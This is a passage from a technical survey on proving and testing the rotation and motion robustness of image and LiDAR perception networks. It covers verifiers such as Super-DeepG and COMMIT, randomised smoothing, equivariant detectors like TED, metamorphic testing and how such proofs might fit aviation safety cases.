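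1. DeepG computes the brightness at a few sample angles and finds the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap. Here this is 0.2 + 0.2θ, where θ is the angle in degrees. The brightness could still dip below the line between two samples.
2. It computes an upper limit on how fast the gap between brightness and line can change. Suppose this limit is 0.4 per degree.
3. It measures the gap at the midpoints of short intervals and lowers the line far enough to rule out a dip in between. If the intervals are 0.1 degrees wide, every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a midpoint. A brightness that is on or above the line at every midpoint can therefore fall at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 below it anywhere, and 0.18 + 0.2θ is a valid lower bound for all angles from 0 to 2 degrees.

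The same steps give an upper line, for example 0.42 + 0.1θ.

A verifier then propagates these lines through the network. Suppose a neuron subtracts a second pixel from the first, and the second lies between 0.10 + 0.2θ and 0.14 + 0.2θ. The result is at least (0.18 + 0.2θ) − (0.14 + 0.2θ) = 0.04, so it is positive at every angle. With only a fixed range for each pixel, the verifier would have to subtract the second pixel's highest value, 0.54, from the first pixel's lowest, 0.18, and could prove only that the result is at least −0.36.

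Nonlinear layers make the bounds looser. If the input to a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, a typical verifier bounds the output from above by a straight line that rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. For an input of 0, this line allows outputs up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. This slack builds up from layer to layer. After the last layer, the verifier checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. If so, the image has a certificate for the whole range of angles. If not, either the network changes its answer at some angle or the bounds are too loose to prove that it doesn't.

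### From DeepG to Super-DeepG

The main way to avoid loose bounds is to split the range of angles into short intervals and verify each one separately, but DeepG was too slow to do this extensively. Super-DeepG, the program by Cohen and colleagues, removes the two slowest parts. For the first step, they prove that the best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise raising it would reduce the average gap. The program can therefore try each sample with a simple formula instead of calling an optimisation solver for every pixel. For the third step, it uses a fixed set of intervals instead of refining them one by one. A graphics processor can then handle all pixels at once.

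The table shows results on the first 100 test images of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

| Images and change | Correct without change (%) | Certified (%) | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to ±30° | 98 | 98 | 210.7 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, shift up to ±1 pixel in both directions | 99 | 98 | 460.9 | 1.34 |
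| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±10° | 74 | 65 | 2,389.7 | 7.58 |

DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU, so part of the speed-up comes from the hardware. Certification with 1-degree intervals, as in the first row, proved the network right on 98 percent of the digits. With 6-degree intervals, the certified share of the same digits fell to 86 percent. The 12-point drop comes entirely from loose bounds, since the finer intervals had already shown that the network is right on 98 percent.

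Splitting doesn't always help. FGV, a faster program that bounds pixels by fixed ranges, certified at most 23 percent of the CIFAR-10 images on the same network, no matter how short Cohen and colleagues made the intervals. On networks whose training was designed for FGV, the two programs certified about the same share.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead fits the brightness curve more closely, replacing the single line with several connected linear pieces. With 6-degree intervals, this method certified 91 percent of the MNIST digits, compared with 86 percent for Super-DeepG, but it took 28.3 seconds per image instead of 1.14.

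Larger images remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The number of intervals also grows quickly with the number of motion parameters. The shifts in the table have two parameters, and steps of 0.2 pixels give 10 × 10 = 100 cells. A rigid motion in space has six parameters, so ten steps in each would give a million cells per image. Proving that a network is SE(3)-equivariant avoids this growth because it doesn't require a search through the motions.

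### Verifying camera motion

In-plane rotations and shifts cover only a few of the ways a camera moves. The homographies of Durand and colleagues, derived in the previous section, also cover yaw, pitch and changes of position in front of a flat scene. Their method bounds each pixel's value with two-piece linear functions of the camera's movement, then passes the bounds to a verifier called VENUS. It assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view of the flat surface.

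Their certified shares on MNIST fall quickly as the range of yaw angles grows:

| Yaw from 0° up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits certified (%) | 76 | 68 | 57 | 41 | 25 | 0 |

Roll was easier, with 61 percent certified for up to 5 degrees, and pitch was harder, with 5 percent. Training had made these networks more robust to small changes in pixel values, but it evidently gave them little provable robustness to camera motion. Durand and colleagues point out that large ranges make the pixel curves hard to approximate, so the zero at 10 degrees doesn't mean that every digit becomes unreadable. The usual remedy is to split the range, and the results of Super-DeepG suggest that this could make a considerable difference.

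The traffic-sign networks did worst. The verifier certified none of their test images for any of the six movements, even for yaw, pitch or roll of up to 5 degrees. Verification took about an hour and a half on average, and the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases, so at least some of these failures are undecided. One possible cause of the failures was the artificial black borders of the transformed images. Filling the borders with a reflection of the image raised the certified share on CIFAR-10 from 34 to 42 percent for yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, but it made no difference for the traffic signs.

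Durand and colleagues also verified a network that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach. They could certify only 16 percent of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 500 metres from the runway, a sideways movement of 10 centimetres shifts the runway in the image by 0.2 pixels. A classifier would have to be very unstable to change its answer for most images after such a small shift, so loose bounds probably account for part of the low 16 percent figure.

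The network's training had not aimed at robustness either. Built-in invariance to image rotation could have helped only with roll.

### Keypoints on a parked aircraft

A certificate for a classifier only has to show that the label stays the same, whereas a certificate for a network that locates an object has to show that its numerical errors stay within limits. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft. Other software uses these keypoints to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera.

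Earlier methods checked each keypoint separately, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose the calculation tolerates an error of up to 4 pixels in the distance between the two wingtips. Separate checks have to limit the error at each wingtip to 2 pixels, in case the errors point in opposite directions. If both predicted wingtips are 3 pixels too far left, they fail the separate checks even though the distance between them is still right. Luo and Liu instead search for a combination of keypoint errors that breaks the joint limit. If they can prove that none exists, they certify the image.

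The joint method certified 99.5 percent of the images and the separate checks certified 47.5 percent when one foreign object was pasted into the background and the allowed pose error was 10 degrees and 4 to 20 metres. With limits ten times as strict, the joint method certified only 10.3 percent, although random tests found no violation in 88.7 percent. Objects that overlapped the aircraft made certification harder. With four of them, the certified share under the looser limits was 51.6 percent.

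Luo and Liu's certificates cover pasted objects and small changes in brightness and contrast, but not rotations or shifts. Their method describes the possible inputs as blends of a few images, which doesn't work for motion. A half-and-half blend of an image and a copy rotated by 10 degrees is a double exposure, not the image rotated by 5 degrees. To cover camera motion, the method would need pixel bounds like DeepG's.

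### Randomised smoothing and the interpolation problem

Unlike the verifiers described so far, which have to track every operation inside the network, randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many randomly changed copies of the input and reports the most common output, or the median if the outputs are numbers. Nearby inputs produce largely the same random copies, so their smoothed outputs can't differ much.

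For a point-cloud classifier, Schuchardt and Günnemann give the standard certificate. If the random noise on each coordinate has standard deviation σ, and the network answers "car" with probability p, the smoothed answer remains "car" for every perturbation smaller than

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 5 centimetres and p = 0.99, r is 0.05 × 2.33, or about 0.12 metres. Since p has to be estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

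This radius covers sensor noise but hardly any rotation. If 100 laser points lie on a car 20 metres away, turning the cloud by 1 degree moves each point by 35 centimetres, a total perturbation of 3.5 metres in Euclidean norm. A radius of 0.12 metres therefore covers a rotation of only about 0.03 degrees.

Engineers can instead smooth over the angle by rotating each copy of the input through a random angle. If these angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and p is again 0.99, the same formula gives a certified range of about 23 degrees. This works because rotating the input by α and then by a random angle θ is the same as rotating it once by α + θ.

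The last statement is exact for points but fails for images, because interpolated rotations do not combine this way. An attacker who tilts the image before the system receives it can so produce copies that the formula doesn't cover. A valid certificate needs an upper bound on the interpolation error for every angle in the range, and enough robustness to pixel changes to tolerate that error.

### COMMIT: a camera and a LiDAR together

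When a car ahead turns, no formula gives the new image and point cloud from the old ones. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a driving simulator. It turns the car in steps of 0.1 degrees, simulates the camera and lidar at each step, and adds random noise to the pixels and laser points.

Their theorem extends the results from these steps to the angles in between. Let M_x be the largest distance between an image at any angle and the nearest simulated one, let M_p be the same for point clouds, and let σ_x and σ_p be the noise levels. The median confidence of the detector at any angle is then at least the lowest value, over all steps, of the confidence at percentile

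Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

For example, if M_x/σ_x is 0.6 and M_p/σ_p is 0.8, the square root is 1 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. If at least 84 percent of the noisy copies at every step give a confidence of 0.8 or more, the median confidence is at least 0.8 at all angles. Huang and colleagues bound the seven numbers that define the box in the same way and then calculate the smallest overlap with the true box possible within these ranges.

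The evaluation covered four detectors in 62 simulated scenes. "Found" is the percentage of scenes with a certified confidence of at least 0.8, and "placed" is the percentage with a certified overlap of at least 0.5. Overlap is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover.

| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to ±10°: found / placed | Turn up to ±30°: found / placed | Distance 10–15 m: found / placed |
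|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 27.4 / 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In the published conference version, Huang and colleagues highlight certified detection in all scenes and certified overlap in 53.2 percent for turns of up to 30 degrees. The first figure comes from FocalsConv, which has no certified overlap, and the second comes from CLOCs, which has certified detection in only half the scenes.

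Some of the zeros reflect real failures. For rotations of up to 15 degrees, a fine search found an angle in every scene at which the smoothed FocalsConv placed the box badly. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the same search found no such angle, so that zero comes from loose bounds.

The certificates assume that, within each small step, the sensor data strays no further from the simulated data than it does at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this empirically but did not prove it. It could fail if, for example, a laser beam slips past the edge of the car, hits a distant wall and then lands on the car again within one step. The certificates hold with 95 percent confidence for images of only 64 by 87 pixels, and nobody has shown that the results carry over from the simulator to real sensors. The certificates also apply to the smoothed detector, so the vehicle has to run the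 network on several noisy copies of each scan. Certifying a range of ±30 degrees takes 600,000 noisy samples per scene.

In return, COMMIT covers a motion that equivariance proofs exclude, the turning of a single car.

### Combining the two kinds of guarantee

A smoothing certificate can cover a whole orbit only if the smoothed classifier keeps the original classifier's symmetry. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that smoothing a rotation-invariant classifier with equal noise in all directions leaves it rotation-invariant, because such noise looks the same after any rotation. In the example above, the radius of 0.12 metres then applies to the distance that remains after the best possible alignment of the two point clouds. The certificate therefore covers a scan that has turned by 30 degrees and also contains 0.1 metres of noise. Without invariance, it would have covered rotations only up to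 0.03 degrees.

They also ask whether invariance can justify a still larger radius. The standard formula allows for the worst classifier consistent with the observed probability p, and that classifier may not be invariant. Considering only invariant classifiers gives the best certificate obtainable from p and the symmetry alone. In their experiments, this certificate was sometimes much stronger, but the simpler method came close when the noise was small.

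For outputs that should turn with the input, Schuchardt and colleagues developed equivariance-preserving smoothing. The smoothed model is equivariant if the network is equivariant, the noise turns with the input, and the rule that summarises the noisy outputs is equivariant too. Taking the median of each coordinate, as COMMIT does, can violate the last condition. If a detector places a car at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on three noisy copies of the input, the medians give (0, 0). After a 45-degree turn, the positions are (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the medians give (0, 0.71) instead of (0, 0). COMMIT would therefore break the symmetry of an exactly equivariant detector. The centre of the smallest circle that contains at least half of the positions is a safer choice, because the circle turns with them.

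If the smoothed model is equivariant, Proposition 2 extends the smoothing certificate to every transformed copy of the input. Schuchardt and colleagues tested the approach on point-cloud classification and molecular force prediction, not on vehicle data, so its value for a LiDAR detector is unknown.

Symmetry can also reduce the work of deterministic verification. If a classifier is exactly invariant to quarter turns, an engineer has to verify only the angles from 0 to 90 degrees. Rotating an image by 120 degrees, for example, is the same as rotating it by 30 degrees and then by a quarter turn. For a square image rotated about its centre, the quarter turn only rearranges pixels. With 1-degree intervals, the engineer has to verify 90 intervals instead of 360. The verification covers the angles between quarter turns, for which the group convolution proof gives no guarantee.

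### Does invariance cost robustness to small pixel changes?

One objection to this combination is that invariance may make a network easier to fool. Schuchardt and Günnemann cite two experimental studies in which training against small pixel changes made networks less robust to transformations such as rotation, and training for rotation made them less robust to pixel changes. A third study examined how shift invariance can make image classifiers less robust.

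Making a classifier invariant to shifts can make it less robust to small pixel changes. Suppose an image has 28 by 28 pixels, all zero except for one spot, and a classifier has to tell bright spots (+1) from dark ones (−1). If the spot is always in the same place, the classifier can use that pixel alone, and an attacker has to change it by 1 to reach the decision boundary. A linear classifier that is invariant to cyclic shifts must give all 784 pixels the same weight, so its output depends only on their sum. An attacker can then reach the boundary by changing every pixel by 1/784, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1/28, or about 0.036.

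But the comparison is unfair if the spot can appear anywhere. An ordinary linear classifier then needs a positive weight on every pixel, and for the position with the smallest weight, a change of at most 0.036 is again enough to change the classification. The weakness comes from using a linear classifier, not from the invariance. A nonlinear classifier that adds the brightest and darkest values in the image is also invariant to shifts, and it tolerates changes of up to 0.71. No classifier can do better at every position, because a bright spot and a dark spot in different places are only 1.41 apart.

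The experimental evidence has a similar gap, since Schuchardt and Günnemann note that the two training studies did not examine networks that are invariant by design. They do not claim to resolve the trade-off, and their certificates measure the robustness that a given network has. A fair test should also compare networks over the whole orbit. By the definition of Schuchardt and colleagues, an ordinary network that tolerates 0.2 metres of noise at one heading and none at another is less robust than an equivariant network that tolerates 0.15 metres at every heading. This argument depends on the task having the symmetry.

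### The guarantees side by side

| Method | Inputs covered | Size of motion | Property proved | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equivariance | All | Every transformation in the group | Outputs transform with inputs; correctness not included | Every layer respects the symmetry; data transform as assumed | Design and audit of the network; no calculation per input |
| Super-DeepG | Each verified image | ±10° to ±30° for small images | Correct label throughout the range | Motion follows the image formula, including interpolation | 0.4 to 8 seconds per small image |
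| Homography verification | Each verified image | A few degrees, or up to 1 metre | Correct label throughout the range | Flat scene unless the camera only turns; no occlusion; known lens | About 50 seconds to 1.5 hours per image |
| Keypoint verification | Each verified image and its blends | None; pasted objects, brightness, contrast | Joint keypoint error within limits | Real changes lie within the blends | About 10 seconds to 4 minutes per image |
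| COMMIT | Each simulated scene | One car turning up to ±30° or 10–15 metres away | Minimum confidence and box overlap, at 95 percent confidence | Fine steps capture the motion; simulator is realistic | 600,000 noisy samples per scene for ±30° |
| Smoothing with exact symmetry | Each tested input and its orbit | Whole group, plus small noise | Stable output, with stated confidence | Network, noise and summary rule share the symmetry | Many network runs per input, also in use |

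## Are equivariant detectors more reliable on driving and robot data?

On standard driving datasets, networks with built-in rotation equivariance usually score a few points higher than the non-equivariant networks they were based on. These scores measure average accuracy on test scans with much the same mix of headings as the training scans, so they don't show whether a detector that finds a car at one heading also finds it at others. Testing that requires rotating recorded scans in software or moving a real sensor, and few researchers have done either.

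### TED on KITTI and Waymo

TED, the detector that runs shared weights on several rotated copies of a scan, ranked first for cars on the KITTI leaderboard in August 2022. Wu, Wen and colleagues built it on Voxel-RCNN, an ordinary detector. On KITTI's 3,769 validation scans, the LiDAR-only version of TED reached an average precision of 87.9 for moderately difficult cars, compared with 85.3 for Voxel-RCNN.

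Part of this gain came from the training data rather than equivariance. TED was trained on data that included nearby objects thinned out by software to look like distant ones, and adding the same objects to Voxel-RCNN's training raised its score to 85.7. TED with a single rotation also scored 85.7, so the other 2.2 points came with the additional rotations.

Using more rotations adds computation as well as symmetry. To separate the two effects, Wu, Wen and colleagues ran Voxel-RCNN, an ordinary detector, on several transformed copies of each scan and merged the boxes. This scored 86.7, which is a little under half of the gain that TED achieved, and took 0.27 seconds per scan, three times as long as TED's 0.09.

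On the leaderboard's test set, TED scored 85.3 and Voxel-RCNN scored 81.6, but the submitted version of TED used camera images as well as lidar, while Voxel-RCNN uses only lidar. The best earlier detector that used both sensors scored 84.8, only 0.5 points below TED.

The largest improvements were for pedestrians. On the Waymo dataset, TED raised their average precision from 67.9 to 73.5. When the score also included predicted heading, the gain rose from 5.6 to 7.6 points, so TED was also better at estimating which way pedestrians faced. For vehicles, the gain was only 1.8 points by either measure.

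All of these figures are average accuracy. In a separate test, Wu, Wen and colleagues rotated and mirrored the KITTI scans in software, in six combinations, and found that TED's average precision was more stable than Voxel-RCNN's. This comes closer to testing consistency, but individual detections can change while the average stays stable, so a test of consistency has to compare detections car by car. For example, a detector could find 88 of the same 100 cars at each of two headings but miss a different 12 each time, so that 24 cars are detected at only one heading.

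### Segmenting LiDAR sequences

Zhu and colleagues made equivariant versions of two non-equivariant networks that label every LiDAR point with a class and an object identity. Their main score, from 0 to 100, combines how well a network classifies points with how consistently it gives each object's points the same identity over time. On the SemanticKITTI validation data, equivariance raised the score from 62.7 to 65.0 for one network and from 67.0 to 70.1 for the other. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the second network improved from 60.5 to 67.3. These scores also measure average accuracy on ordinary recordings.

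Objects such as cars and people benefited most. Their class score rose by 6.2 points in the better network, compared with 1.1 points for backgrounds such as roads and buildings. Zhu and colleagues suspect that objects have more rotational symmetry than backgrounds do.

They also tested whether the better network's way of predicting object centres might explain its higher score. For each point, it predicts an arrow to the centre of the object, first assigning the arrow to one of a few directions, which might make the task easier. When they added this step to the ordinary network, the score fell from 67.1 to 66.8, while an equivariant network with feature maps of the same size reached 69.8.

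Using the wrong group action on the output hurt performance more than having no equivariance. The output arrows should rotate with the scene, but when Zhu and colleagues treated them as invariant by averaging over the orientations, an equivariant network's score fell from 69.2 to 61.6.

### Indian traffic in 360 degrees

Darshan and colleagues used features modelled on TED's in their three-sector pipeline. They labelled 5,200 LiDAR scans from Indian cities, trained on 70 percent of them and tested on the rest. They put each continuous recording entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that nearly identical scans could not appear in both.

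| Class | Labelled objects, approx. | Average precision, seen from above | Average precision, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36,000 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| Bus | 3,000 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| Truck | 5,200 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Cyclist | 4,800 | 73.2 | 69.5 |
| Motorcyclist | 15,000 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| Pedestrian | 8,000 | 67.5 | 61.0 |

Object size seems to matter more than the number of examples, since buses were the rarest class and came second. The pedestrian score can't be compared with KITTI results because Darshan and colleagues required a box overlap of 0.7 for every class, while KITTI requires only 0.5 for pedestrians.

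We cannot tell from the table whether equivariance helped, because Darshan and colleagues neither ran another detector on their data nor tested their own without equivariance. They also trained on scans rotated by up to 120 degrees in either direction, so augmentation could account for any robustness to heading. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from releasing the data, so nobody else can make the comparison for now.

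They also did not measure how consistency varied with heading. They describe more consistent localisation during large changes of heading, but call this evidence qualitative. They could have measured it by driving the vehicle round a bend and checking whether the boxes of parked cars stayed in place on the map.

### Real sensors that return to the same place

The best evidence about physical motion comes from localisation rather than object detection. RING#, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, locates a vehicle by comparing its current scan with scans from an earlier drive. They tested it on recordings from a Segway robot and from a car in Oxford. The sensor's position, its heading and the visible parts of the scene differed between visits.

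In one test, each method received a map scan from within 10 metres and had to estimate the relative position to within 2 metres and the heading to within 5 degrees. RING# succeeded in 97 percent of cases for the robot and 87 percent for the car. Two predecessors with hand-designed features for handling rotation scored 88 and 91 percent for the robot, and 78 and 83 percent for the car. EgoNN, which matches learned local features, succeeded in 71 percent of cases for the robot and 63 percent for the car.

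The advantage was smaller on the full task, where the method must also pick the right map scan. In unfamiliar places and different seasons, RING# located the robot in 82 percent of cases and EgoNN in 67 percent. For the car, the figures were 80 and 79 percent. The gap may be wider for the robot because its recordings contain more changes of viewpoint, whereas a car usually passes a place in one of two directions.

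These results show that a network with built-in symmetry can work well when a real sensor moves. They don't isolate the effect of the symmetry, because RING# also compares the current scan with every map scan, while EgoNN first selects one map scan and uses only that.

### Aerial images

Objects in aerial photographs can face any direction, so aerial detection should suit equivariant networks particularly well. In *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether exact equivariance is worth having when an approximate version is easier to build.

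The detector MessDet has an exactly equivariant version and an approximately equivariant one. The exact version has an extra layer, with a filter 4 pixels wide, before each layer with a stride of 2, so that no pixels are left over. For example, the extra layer reduces a width of 1,024 to 1,023, and the next layer reduces 1,023 to 512. The approximate version omits the extra layers.

Other ways to avoid leftover pixels have drawbacks for detection. Padding one side of the image can misalign the features with the objects, and pooling over 2×2 pixels discards detail needed to detect small objects. One of the datasets, DOTA-v1.5, includes objects smaller than 10 pixels.

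Wu, Wang and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy with exceptionally few parameters on DOTA and DIOR-R, two collections of aerial images. They also found that the equivariance error under rotation fell during training in the approximate version, while the exact version has none by design. The extra layers in the exact version add weights, so if it scores higher, the extra capacity may be part of the reason.

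### Can augmentation and scale do the same job?

Kumar calls the choice between equivariance and augmentation an open question. In his view, equivariance models the physics better and depends less on the training data, but it usually takes more computation and it requires a suitable mathematical description, which may not exist. Augmentation is simple and fast but gives no mathematical guarantee.

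Augmentation, which means training on geometrically transformed copies of the data, works in practice. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that AlphaFold 3, a large system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, relies on it. *SEIS* (2026) measured how much geometric information survives inside image networks and found that augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

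More training data can make a network more equivariant even without augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trained networks to sharpen coarse simulations of turbulent flow, and their equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew. Turbulence contains similar swirls in many orientations, so the data already contain rotated examples. The effect was weaker near a wall, which gives the flow a preferred direction. Roads also give cars a preferred direction, so by analogy, a network may learn less about rotation from a large driving dataset than from an equally large set of aerial images.

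A compromise is to encourage equivariance before the main training. Hegde, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Spatio-Temporal Self-Supervision for LiDAR Object Detection*, first trained part of a detector on unlabelled scans. One training task was to recognise which of 10 angles a scan had been rotated by, which forces the features to retain the orientation.

They then trained the whole detector on labelled KITTI scans. With 5 percent of the labels, equivariant pretraining raised the SECOND detector's mean average precision from 55.0 to 58.6. Pretraining for invariance lowered it to 52.9, as one would expect when the predicted boxes have to turn with the scene. However, a third method, which predicts the parts of space that are occupied, reached 59.7, so equivariance was not the only useful training signal.

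Hegde and colleagues conclude that their method matters mainly when labels are scarce. When trained with all the labels, Voxel-RCNN gained only 0.6 points, but SECOND still gained 3.1, so the conclusion may not hold for every detector. They measured average accuracy, and this kind of training doesn't guarantee that the trained detector is equivariant.

The evidence for building equivariance into a network comes mainly from tests on orientations missing from the training data. Of the image networks Edixhoven and colleagues tested, only the exactly equivariant one kept its accuracy on such orientations. But a developer who augments the training data with rotations would normally include those orientations. Wang designed a synthetic experiment to address this objection. The equivariant network trains on a quarter circle of orientations. An ordinary network about six times its size trains on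 the same scenes, rotated over a range that grows in steps from a quarter circle to the full circle.

A LiDAR version of this experiment would compare, at equal running time, an equivariant detector with a larger ordinary one trained on all headings, and check each car at each heading. None of the driving studies above did all of this, though TED's comparison with the merged outputs of Voxel-RCNN comes closest. The studies show that built-in equivariance often improves average accuracy, but not that it makes a driving detector more consistent than good augmentation would.

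### Memory and speed

Whether equivariance increases the total size of a detector's feature maps depends on what the designer keeps fixed. TED adds rotated copies to a detector of a given width. In one of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues kept the total size constant, so more rotations left fewer channels for each.

| Rotations | TED, average precision | TED, scans per second | Segmentation score | Segmentation, scans per second |
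|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7 | 20.1 | 67.1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 87.1 | 14.4 | 67.3 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 87.9 | 11.1 | 69.3 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 88.0 | 9.3 | 69.8 | 1.27 |
| 6 | – | – | 69.0 | 1.39 |

Each additional rotation slows TED down, and a fourth adds almost nothing to its accuracy. With three rotations, it needs about twice as much memory as Voxel-RCNN and just keeps up with a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, at least on the desktop graphics card used for the test.

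The segmentation network becomes faster because its filters have fewer weights. With n rotations and c channels for each, a layer's weight count is proportional to n·c², which is 65,536 for one rotation with 256 channels and 16,384, a quarter as many, for four rotations with 64 channels each. Accuracy also improves up to four rotations, then drops slightly, probably because too few channels remain for each. Equivariance therefore doesn't always slow a network down, but even the fastest version here is far too slow for a moving vehicle.

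### Metamorphic testing

Testing a detector on LiDAR scans normally requires boxes drawn by hand. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking how two of the detector's outputs relate. The tester runs the detector on a scan, transforms the scan in a way that should change the boxes predictably, runs the detector again and compares the results. For a detector f, a scan x and a rotation g, the relation to check is f(g·x) = g·f(x).

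Researchers have applied the idea to many other changes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes DeepTest, which looks for inconsistent driving behaviour when the lighting or weather in an image changes. It also describes a framework that tests simulated drones under changes in geometry and surroundings. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes MetaLiDAR, which inserts, removes or transforms single objects in a LiDAR scan.

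Zhou and Sun found that a few random LiDAR points outside the area of interest could make a driving system overlook nearby obstacles. Equivariance would not have prevented this, because adding points is not a rotation or a translation.

Transforming single objects tests a case that a proof for whole scenes doesn't cover, but it is harder to do correctly. If a tester turns one recorded car by 90 degrees, its points still come from the side that originally faced the sensor rather than the side it would now see, so a failed test may be a false alarm.

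If the relation is valid and the outputs disagree by more than the tolerance, at least one of them is wrong. Outputs that agree may still both be wrong, so a passed test shows consistency on the tested pairs and has to be combined with evidence of accuracy.

For an ordinary detector, tests on labelled scans and tests on rotated scans can together come close to what a proof of equivariance would provide. Suppose the detector places every car within 0.4 metres of its true position in 1,000 independent labelled scans. An engineer can then be 95 percent confident that at most 0.3 percent of scans contain a larger error. Unlabelled scans are much cheaper, so the engineer also rotates each of 100,000 independent ones by a random angle and finds that no box deviates by more than 0.1 metres from its expected position. With the same confidence, at most 0.003 percent of pairs of original and rotated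 scans contain a larger deviation.

An error above 0.5 metres on a rotated scan requires either an error above 0.4 metres on the original scan or a deviation above 0.1 metres between the two. At most about 0.303 percent of randomly rotated scans therefore contain an error above 0.5 metres, and the two bounds hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.

This result applies to a randomly chosen heading, whereas a proof of equivariance covers every heading in every scene, including the worst. If the detector failed in every scene, but only within a window of a thousandth of a degree, the 100,000 random rotations would have a 76 percent chance of missing the fault.

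## What could a safety case or an approval authority take from an equivariance proof?

An equivariance proof can replace tests that repeat the same scene at different headings. In a safety case, this supports one claim among many.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still working on its rules for AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March, EASA has yet to respond, and a second proposal for particular fields of aviation will follow. EASA (2026) also released a third issue of its guidance, the Concept Paper, for comment until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations that do not require a human to be present.

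In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarises what it expects from applicants. They must show that the system performs its intended function safely within its declared operational domain, that the data represent this domain, and that the model generalises and is robust. The paper does not mention symmetry or equivariance.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes EASA's earlier guidance in more detail. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, wrote it from the applicant's side. An equivariance proof could help with several of the numbered objectives it lists. The second and third columns of the table are an interpretation, not EASA's position.

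| EASA objective | What the proof could contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiable generalisation bounds (LM-04) | Extends a bound from the tested headings to others in the group | The bound itself, which needs independent test scenes |
| Good performance on independent, realistic data (LM-02, LM-05) | Fewer headings per test scene | Accuracy at the tested headings |
| No loss of performance when the model moves to the aircraft's computer (LM-06) | A test without labels, since turned inputs must give turned outputs | Errors that are the same at every heading |
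| Data suited to the operational domain (DM-07, DM-08) | Less need to cover every heading | Coverage of all other conditions |

The first row looks the most promising, because Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to support their bounds with theoretical analysis as well as tests. Robustness is harder because EASA's guidance includes resilience to small input changes, and equivariance alone does not limit how much those changes affect the output. An applicant would have to add a certificate such as the one Durand and colleagues computed for their runway classifier, which covered only a small share of the images.

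The last row concerns the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the ODD also guides how developers select and collect their data. Suppose a road vehicle developer wants test data for all 160 combinations of 5 road types, 4 kinds of weather and 8 evenly spaced headings. Exact equivariance to quarter turns reduces the number of combinations to 40, and equivariance to all turns about the vertical axis reduces it to 20.

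A proof that holds for all weights also keeps the symmetry argument independent of the training software, because engineers can check the symmetry of the finished model directly. EASA prefers applicants to rely on training software as little as possible, and expects them to qualify it if they claim credit for the training process.

Even so, learned components cannot yet be approved for the most critical aviation functions. Aviation grades software and hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A and B. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard from the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, also goes no higher than level C, and it covers only models that train on labelled examples and stop learning before use.

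The committee's August 2025 presentation of this draft does not mention symmetry either. It treats a model and the data processing it needs as a single unit for assurance. For a LiDAR detector, that unit would include the voxel grid, so a proof about the network alone would cover only part of the unit. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE has listed a target date of 31 December 2026. The final text may differ from the draft.

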